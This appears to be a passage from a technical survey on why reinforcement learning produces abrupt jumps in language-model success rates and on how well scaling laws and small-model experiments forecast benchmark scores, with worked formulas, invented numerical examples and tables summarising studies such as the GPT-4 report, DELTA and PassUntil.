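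A short calculation shows why progress then speeds up so sharply. Suppose the model makes a single choice between a right and a wrong answer. Its chance of choosing the right one, p, depends on one adjustable number z through the logistic function, p = σ(z). The average reward is then simply p. Exact policy gradient, which averages over all possible answers instead of a sample, changes z in proportion to the effect on the average reward:

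dz/dt = dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The rate of change of p is dp/dz times dz/dt, so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is close to p², so a model that succeeds twice as often improves four times as fast. The time needed to get from a starting rate p₀ to 50 percent is

T = 1/p₀ + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 1/(1 − p₀)

For small p₀ this is roughly 1/p₀. A model that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 units of time to reach 10 percent, and only 27 more to go from 10 to 90 percent. After 5,000 units, its success rate has only doubled, to 1 in 5,000. GRPO's weights shorten the wait about fourfold with groups of 16, but it still grows as 1/p₀. Training directly on the right answer, with −ln p as the loss, would bring the same model to 50 percent in about 10 units.

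The jump appears even in a continuous metric, so the choice of metric doesn't explain it. As p climbs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which takes 99 percent of the wait, −ln p falls slowly. It then drops sharply. The model has only shifted probability between two answers it could already give, so a continuous metric can change suddenly without any change in the model's algorithm.

Real models train on many problems at once, and progress on one can help with another. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses problems that require a chain of steps. As a simplified example, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 10-step problems about 0.1 percent of the time and 20-step problems about once in a million attempts. If practice on the 10-step problems raises its accuracy per step to 90 percent, it will solve about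 12 percent of the 20-step problems and can start learning from those too.

Huang and colleagues prove that training moves steadily from easy to hard problems when the difficulty levels are close together, and stalls for long periods between levels when they are far apart. They found the same pattern in experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths. The proof assumes that the network can already carry out each step perfectly and only has to learn how to combine them.

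### From no measured successes to almost none missed

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can learn to solve a type of problem it has never been seen to solve. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions written in it during pretraining. In one puzzle family, HAS, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

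Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the HAS test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, so the researchers added a warm-up phase that gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with the model still producing hardly any complete solutions. The researchers then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply. The trained model solved nearly all of the 100 test problems, none of which it had trained on.

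Sun and colleagues call this grokking. But in modular arithmetic, the network already answered its training examples correctly during the plateau, while here the score on the training problems was also flat.

Zero measured successes doesn't mean a success rate of zero, as with the smallest GPT-3 models' sums. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be an 88 percent chance that all 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 problems) failed. But during the 450-step plateau in training, the model produced about 346,000 answers (16 for each of 48 problems per step). At the same rate, three or four of them would be expected to be correct even if the model had not improved.

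The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS and in the smaller model on two other sets of problems. But on a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up only if the puzzles were of the right kind. Training on a family about matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, while training on a family of similar difficulty about comparing numbers did not.

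The researchers tested how far such skills transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. After a jump in performance at around step 200, the model solved 70 to 85 percent of new basic problems, 15 to 50 percent of medium ones and under 10 percent of hard ones. It also solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box and gravity. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different approach, such as those with balls that bounce in a perfectly repeating path. Because the model could already solve some basic problems before training, these results don't show how far a skill learned from zero would transfer.

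On ordinary maths problems, apparent jumps can be mostly noise. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 answers was right. By that rule, a problem with a constant success rate of 1 percent counts as solved 47 percent of the time. In one comparison, about 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. But they found that wrong answers to problems the model was about to solve showed more uncertainty near the beginning. They used this signal to train the model on groups of answers that were all wrong, which raised the share of AIME 2024 competition problems solved within 256 attempts by 10 percentage points, or three problems out of 30.

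### New abilities or amplified ones

The usual test of whether training has added an ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1 percent and a pass@1024 of 64 percent.

The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem in 1 percent of attempts. After training, it solves half the problems in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 has risen from 1 to 40 percent, but its pass@1024 has fallen from almost 100 to 50 percent.

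Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families, in maths, programming and visual reasoning, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything its trained version could, given enough attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

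They conclude that training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. As further evidence, they show that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, averaged over tokens. This evidence is weaker, partly because it comes from only two problems. As with the 40-digit sums, an average over tokens can also hide the one step that matters.

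By comparison, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would also achieve this. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) uses a toy model to explain why it might. Training first concentrates on answers that are already common, which narrows the range of answers. Once the common answers stop improving, training may reach rarer ones.

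*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on maths usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. The researchers also had a language model sort solutions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (2.66 on average, compared with 3.24), but 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

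This doesn't mean those strategies are new. If the base model uses a strategy 5 percent of the time, 16 samples have a 44 percent chance of missing it. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model which only reweights existing strategies can do better at large k if training amplifies rare strategies that work on the test problems, or worse if training suppresses strategies that those problems need.

On ordinary maths benchmarks, amplification explains most of the evidence. HAS is less clear, because the warm-up changed the model before any complete solution was common enough to reinforce. The model may have learned to combine steps it already knew into a program it would almost never have written before. Every answer has some probability under the base model, so the useful question is whether that probability was high enough for training to find the answer by sampling.

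Researchers could find a lower limit on the base model's success rate, however small, without sampling from it. For each correct program that the trained model writes, they would multiply the probabilities that the base model assigns to its tokens, then add the results for many different correct programs. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would mean that ordinary amplification could explain the jump. If the sum stayed near 10⁻³⁰ even with a wide variety of programs, a few hundred thousand samples would have been very unlikely to include a complete solution without the warm-up. Repeating the measurement on the model saved just after the warm-up would show how much that stage contributed. To find out whether the model's procedure had changed, researchers would also need to compare the circuits in copies saved before and after the jump.

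### Forecasting the average score

Although individual skills can appear abruptly, average scores during reinforcement learning follow fairly regular curves, as they do in pretraining. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems, and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model got wrong. They fitted

ln(error rate) = E − s · ln(C), with s = s_max / (1 + N₀/N)

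C is the training compute, N the number of parameters, and E a constant for each model. The slope s measures how quickly the model learns. If s is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the error rate by 21 percent. The slope increases with model size but levels off towards a maximum, s_max, and a model with N₀ parameters has half that slope.

Using only the models with up to 32 billion parameters, the researchers closely predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. This is a modest extrapolation, because the larger model is only 2.25 times the size and the slope was already levelling off in that range. The formula does not specify how E depends on size, so by itself it predicts how fast the larger model improves but not the score it reaches. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Both sets of results concern maths, and the gains hardly carried over to programming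 or science questions.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, forecast longer runs of the same model instead of larger models. They fitted an S-curve to the pass rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, for example, the model has made 20 percent of its total gain at half of C_mid and 80 percent at twice C_mid. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000.

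The ceiling depends on the training method. Calculating the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared only early scores could choose the wrong method. Model size also matters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

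The two formulas can't both hold indefinitely, because the first takes the error rate towards zero and the second stops at a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues derive similar curves as local approximations, and find that how reliable forecasts are depends on the training mixture and the subject tested.

As in the quantization model, the smooth average could be made up of many separate jumps. Suppose each problem jumps once, after an amount of compute inversely proportional to its starting success rate, as in the calculation for a single choice. The average score then depends on how many problems have jumped. If the logarithms of the starting rates follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution, the average follows Khatri and colleagues' formula exactly. Gradual improvement on every problem could produce the same curve, so a good fit isn't evidence for jumps over gradual improvement.

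For the same reason, the curves are little help with a family like HAS, where all the problems jump together. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because they make the fits less stable. On HAS, a forecaster would have only the flat early part before the jump. In the single-choice calculation, 1/p falls in nearly a straight line, so two accurate measurements of p would be enough to predict when the jump happens. But measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10 percent takes around a million answers.

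### The four questions for reinforcement learning

The HAS score counts only complete solutions, and partial credit had already risen before the jump. Tracking the probability the model assigns to known correct programs through the plateau would show whether the model improved as suddenly as its score did.

No one has identified a circuit that forms when the HAS score rises. The single-choice calculation shows that the jump doesn't require one.

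The jump didn't happen without the warm-up. Feeding earlier successful answers back into training made it come sooner but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump come sooner, but training became less stable. These results support the idea that a shortage of correct answers causes the plateau.

Sun and colleagues used the same random seed for all their training runs. If the jump depends on a few lucky answers early on, its timing could vary widely between seeds, and a model might learn to solve a family of problems in one run but stay at zero accuracy on it in another.

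## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. Scaling laws predict the model's loss fairly well, but loss is not the same as a benchmark score. Benchmark forecasts should work best on tasks that small models already do better than chance, because the small models' scores then give some information about the trend. Forecasts have had mixed results even on these tasks.

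### Two forecasts by developers

The best-known forecast comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

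OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a Python function. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. If k = 0.2, using a thousand times as much compute divides the left-hand side by about 4. If the left-hand side starts at 2, it falls to 0.5, and the typical pass rate rises from 14 to 61 percent.

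The formula works only if every model solves every problem at least once, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It split the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gave no numerical errors, so outsiders can't tell how much less accurate the other predictions were.

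Accurately forecasting the average logarithm of the pass rate is also not enough to forecast the score. If a model solves one problem 1 percent of the time and another 100 percent of the time, the geometric mean of its pass rates is 10 percent, but its average score would be about 50 percent.

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a method with two steps, which Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, summarise. Meta first related compute to the loss on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The S-curve allows for a flat stretch near chance and another near the ceiling. In between, however, it magnifies any mistake made in the first step. Take the curve

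accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.8)))

where L is the loss on the correct option. If the true loss is 0.75 and the forecast is 0.80, the predicted accuracy is 62.5 percent and the actual accuracy 71.7. The same mistake between 1.15 and 1.20 changes the prediction by less than one point.

### Scores that fall before they rise

OpenAI gave a task called hindsight neglect as an example of a capability that is still hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the task asks whether a bet was worth taking. In the solved examples in the prompt, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, but in the final question the outcome goes the other way. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $100 and a 10 percent chance of losing $10, and loses. The bet gains $89 on average, so the right answer is yes. A model that has learned from the examples to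 judge bets by their outcomes will answer no.

Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, which is called inverse scaling. This can happen when a wrong option is the more probable continuation of the text. Larger models predict text better and more confidently, so they choose the wrong option more consistently. GPT-4 reversed the trend. When scores fall with size and then rise, researchers call it U-shaped scaling. Wu and Lo found a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions.

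Extrapolating from smaller models can't predict when a trend will reverse. If four models of increasing size score 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent, a straight line predicts 10 percent for the next, which might score 90. OpenAI did not report registering a forecast for hindsight neglect, so the result isn't a failed prediction, but it shows how wrong a forecast from the smaller models would have been.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

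Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, leave out the intermediate loss and fit accuracy to compute. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then fit, separately for each benchmark,

−ln Q = A / C^α

where A and α are positive constants. This is close to OpenAI's formula, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms over problems, while this one uses the logarithm of the average.

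Suppose Q is 0.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.40 at 10²¹. −ln Q is then 43 percent lower at 10²¹, and under the formula it falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. Q would therefore be 0.59 at 10²² and 0.74 at 10²³. At lower compute, it would be 0.06 at 10¹⁹ and 0.007 at 10¹⁸. The curve starts almost flat and then climbs, although the formula contains no threshold.

The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs that used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points. It was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on the GSM8K word problems, at 5.6. The models solved so few of the programming problems in LBPP that an error of 1.5 points was 13 percent of the score.

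A more flexible formula that allows one bend in the curve had an average error of 2.5 points but did better than the simple formula on six of the twelve benchmarks. The results therefore give little reason to think the simple formula is the curve's true shape.

A factor of 6.7 is also a short distance to extrapolate. If the test in the example above has four options, increasing compute from 10²¹ to 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP raises accuracy from 55 to 67 percent. An error of 2 points would be about a sixth of that change.

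The fits also used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, since lower scores varied too much. On a four-option test, where chance is 25 percent, that means a score of at least 30 percent. Krajewski and colleagues report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. When small models are still at chance, the errors can be much larger. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a standard fit gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. As with the biographies, the compute at which a capability starts also depends on the training data. The main mixture contained code and maths, and when the researchers replaced it with C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and maths stayed at chance.

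The researchers also compared the direct formula with the two-step approach on their own runs. The mean error was 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.4 or 4.7 for the two-step versions, depending on how they converted loss into accuracy. The researchers attribute the two-step versions' larger error to mistakes compounding between the steps. A good fit to the smaller runs did not guarantee a good prediction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the two-step S-curve fitted the smaller runs better than the formula with a bend but predicted the larger ones worse. The researchers reimplemented the two-step approach on other models, so their results don't measure the error of Meta's own forecast.

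### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Twelve popular benchmarks may be unusually well behaved. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models of many sizes on several bodies of text. They checked whether scores followed a simple function of the loss on held-out text:

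score = a · e^(cL) + b

L is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly in this way. The other 28 showed one of five patterns as the loss fell:

- Inverse: scores got worse.
- Nonmonotonic: scores changed direction.
- Noisy: scores improved but were widely scattered.
- Trendless: scores had no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores followed an S-curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

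The 39 percent figure does not necessarily contradict Krajewski and colleagues, because the two papers measured different things. Lourie and colleagues sorted curves by shape and did not count failed forecasts. They class a breakthrough task as irregular, although an S-shaped formula might predict it well once the rise has begun. They also included tasks on which models never did much better than chance, where Krajewski and colleagues would have had no usable runs. The figure is still a reason not to assume that a given task will scale smoothly.

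More troubling, Lourie and colleagues found that the shape of the curve can depend on choices that seem unimportant, such as which held-out text researchers use to measure loss. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, both groups followed the same curve when the held-out text came from C4. When it consisted of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the held-out text came from C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was code.

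Each comparison used the same models and scores and changed only the horizontal axis. A likely reason is that some training text teaches a model more about code, which lowers its loss on code without making it any better at choosing the ending of an everyday story.

The set-up of the task also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared the Gadre results with DataDecide, a public collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on many different datasets. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scaled cleanly in DataDecide but changed direction in the Gadre results, which used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide, apparently because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some irregular curves could come from mistakes in the test. An early version of the software behind the Gadre study marked wrong answers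 as correct for one task, which Lourie and colleagues left out of their analysis.

### Rival answers on multiple-choice tests

Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason such scores are hard to predict. A model answers correctly only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

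In this invented example, two models give the same probability to the correct option, and the larger model gives less to its main rival:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Main rival | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Third option | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Fourth option | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Any other text | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Loss on the correct option | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.38 | 0.35 |
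| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |

The model's answer has changed from wrong to right, but the loss on the correct option hasn't changed. That option's share of the probability on the four options is slightly lower, and the Brier score is somewhat better. A forecast based on that loss would have predicted no improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much this matters in five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct option correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total probability of the available options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy tracked compute even less closely. The Brier score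 did not restore the lost information, because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore be hard to predict even if it removes an artificial jump.

They argue that these shifts don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one. Yet Krajewski and colleagues found that average accuracy on a benchmark followed several measures of the models' probabilities, with fitted curves explaining more than 95 percent of the variation. Both results can be true, because within one family of models trained the same way, the average may follow a regular curve even though individual questions don't. But researchers have to measure the curve for each benchmark, since the loss on correct answers doesn't determine it.

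Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be feasible, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. However, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that such forecasts would be accurate.

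### Tuning small models and extrapolating their loss

Even the loss can be hard to forecast from very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of this difficulty to poor choices of hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit.

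The result depended on how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. With 64, the law was recognisable but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The choice of which parameters to count, though much debated, made little difference by comparison.

Small models need a lot of tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations at each size therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. The smaller model will often look worse than it should, which makes the benefit of size look too large.

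The search is practical because the models take so little compute to train. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a run with a billion parameters uses over 60,000 times as much compute as a run with 4 million.

Even with more tuning, scaling laws can predict only so far beyond the data. The researchers fitted several scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs each. The laws agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because they gave widely different estimates of the floor, which is the loss that remains however large the model is. Two invented laws illustrate this. If x is the number of parameters divided by 4 million, law A is 2.0 + 2.0·x^(−0.30) and law B is 1.5 + 2.5·x^(−0.223).

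| Parameters | Law A | Law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 million | 3.32 | 3.34 | 0.02 |
| 32 million | 3.07 | 3.07 | 0.00 |
| 256 million | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 2.25 | 2.04 | 0.22 |
| 100 billion | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.33 |

Up to 32 million parameters, the losses the laws predict differ by less than 0.02, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. At 100 billion parameters, they differ by a third of a unit.

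The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer, one that rescales the network's internal values before each main computation (pre-norm) and one that rescales them after (post-norm). When they let each version have its own floor, they predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes far beyond those they had trained. When they assumed the same floor for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They recommended pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those they had trained and was easier to tune, not because of the predictions for much larger models.

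### When equal loss means equal ability

A loss forecast would be enough to predict benchmark scores if loss determined ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on a result from *LLMs on the Line* that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters or architecture. They checked this by plotting scores on easy science questions against loss, and both versions of the transformer followed a single trend.

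The condition about data is essential because loss is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose the held-out text is half prose and half code. Model A has a loss of 2.0 on prose and 1.0 on code, and model B has 1.8 on prose and 1.2 on code. Both average 1.5, but B is better at predicting prose and will probably do better on reading comprehension. This difference would be expected if A's training data contained more code, but it is unlikely between two models trained on the same mixture, because they learn the same things in roughly the same order.

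Even with fixed data, the correspondence is only approximate, as the MMLU scores of the retrained Qwen2.5 copies showed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on other tasks. It also notes that nobody had tested the earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are harder than most of the benchmarks described here.

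Averaging also discards information that a forecaster could use. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how a language model's scores would change over the rest of its training run. The network received the scores from the first 20 percent of the run and the probabilities that the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves fitted to the average loss, even though the S-curves had the advantage of using the true future loss.

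Another version of the network received only the average probability over all tokens. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, it did worse than a version that received no probabilities and extrapolated from past scores. So the average added little, while the details that averaging removes helped. However, these networks forecast scores later in training and need a large model that has already completed a fifth of its training, so they can't replace a forecast from small models.

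### Choosing training data with small models

A developer can't choose between two sets of training data just by training a small model on each and comparing the losses. The two training losses are measured on different text, and the CoQA example shows that testing both models on the same held-out text can favour either dataset. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their recommendations to changes in the model and leave the choice of data as an open problem.

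The alternative is to compare benchmark scores directly. DataDecide provides models for checking whether the dataset that gives the higher score at a small size also does so at a larger one. Only the order of the datasets matters, so an error that affects both equally does no harm. But small differences are hard to detect. Heineman and colleagues found that on one set of science questions, a model's score varied by nearly two points between copies saved late in training. With that much noise, if dataset A leads dataset B by one point, a single measurement of each could easily pick the wrong one. Averaging over several copies would reduce this noise, but it would not help if the order really changes at larger sizes.

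Hu and colleagues' network put competing training runs in the right final order 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the S-curves and 50 percent for guessing. The network had seen the first fifth of each run, so a ranking based only on smaller models may well be less accurate.

### How far the forecasts reached

The longest extrapolations come with the least information about their errors. OpenAI's forecasts covered a factor of at least a thousand in compute, but OpenAI gave no figures for how far off they were. The study that reported its errors in the most detail covered a factor of less than seven.

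| Study | Quantity predicted | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's loss on internal code | At least 10,000 times the compute | Described as very small; no figure |
| OpenAI | GPT-4's average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times the compute | Small for most groups, too optimistic for the easiest; no figure |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct formula | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks, from runs at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
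| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | Pretraining loss | About 8 times the parameters | Small with 256 combinations of settings; no usable law with 4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Accuracy on 66 tasks later in the same run | From the first 20 percent of training to the rest | 2.0 points on average |

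## Predicting a capability before it appears

Most of the benchmark forecasts described so far started from tasks that small models could already do a little. Even then, only 39 percent of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined improved smoothly. Forecasting is harder when every available model scores at chance. The forecaster then needs another measurement that already differs between these models, and a reason to think it determines when the score will rise.

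### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, with a method they call PassUntil. The model answers the same question over and over, choosing its tokens partly at random, until r of its answers have passed a check. If that takes K attempts, then

estimated success rate = r / K

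The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 attempts. With r = 1, the estimates are too high on average because a few lucky early successes greatly raise the mean. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the mean estimate is about 7 in 1,000.

To extrapolate, they use almost the same formula as OpenAI did for HumanEval, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

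The derivation assumes that the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero at the same speed. The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest. They did this both with a single curve for the whole task and with a separate curve for each question. For questions that small models never answered correctly, the second method relied on the loss on the reference answer.

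| Task | Actual rate | Single curve | Curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first row shows the paper's best-known result, an error of 0.05 percent. On the film task, the same method's prediction was 19 percent too high and worse than the single curve's. The extrapolation is also short, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

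PassUntil works only if a guess almost never succeeds. On a four-option exam, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. For the same reason, the researchers had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "It".

In eight BIG-Bench tasks, the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the curves had gaps because the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. The researchers fitted all these curves afterwards rather than predicting them.

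A chain of steps provably can't explain the acceleration. If −ln(success rate) for every step falls as a power of model size, the fast-improving steps soon stop mattering and the slowest-improving one limits the model's success rate. Acceleration can occur if a network has several ways to solve the task and uses the best one. Suppose −ln(success rate) is 8·x^(−0.1) for one method and 20·x^(−0.5) for another, where x is model size relative to the smallest model. The first method is better until x reaches about 10, and over that range the success rate rises from 0.03 to 0.2 percent. Extending that trend to x = 100 gives 0.6 percent, but at that size the second method succeeds 14 percent of the time.

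A curve based on two methods fitted the five tasks better, but this was to be expected because it has four adjustable constants instead of two. Nobody looked inside the networks for the two circuits.

### Fine-tuning small models to move the threshold

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley developed a method that also works on multiple-choice exams. They fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, by training them further on examples of a particular task. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher pretraining loss than when the models only saw a few examples in the prompt, so weaker models could do the task. Fine-tuning on more examples raised this loss threshold further.

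They describe the score as a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold E, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the steepness of the rise. The constants k, α and C describe how the threshold moves. To forecast the threshold without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

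For example, if k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, the threshold is at a loss of 2.14 with 6,400 fine-tuning examples, 2.07 with 1,600 and 2.00 with 400. For a prompt with five examples, the formula gives 1.78. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the first three thresholds but would have to infer the fourth. Going from 400 examples to 5 is a long extrapolation, and it treats examples in a prompt as if they were a very small amount of fine-tuning. The main argument for treating them this way is that the forecasts worked.

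Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored at or near the level of guessing, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the actual loss.

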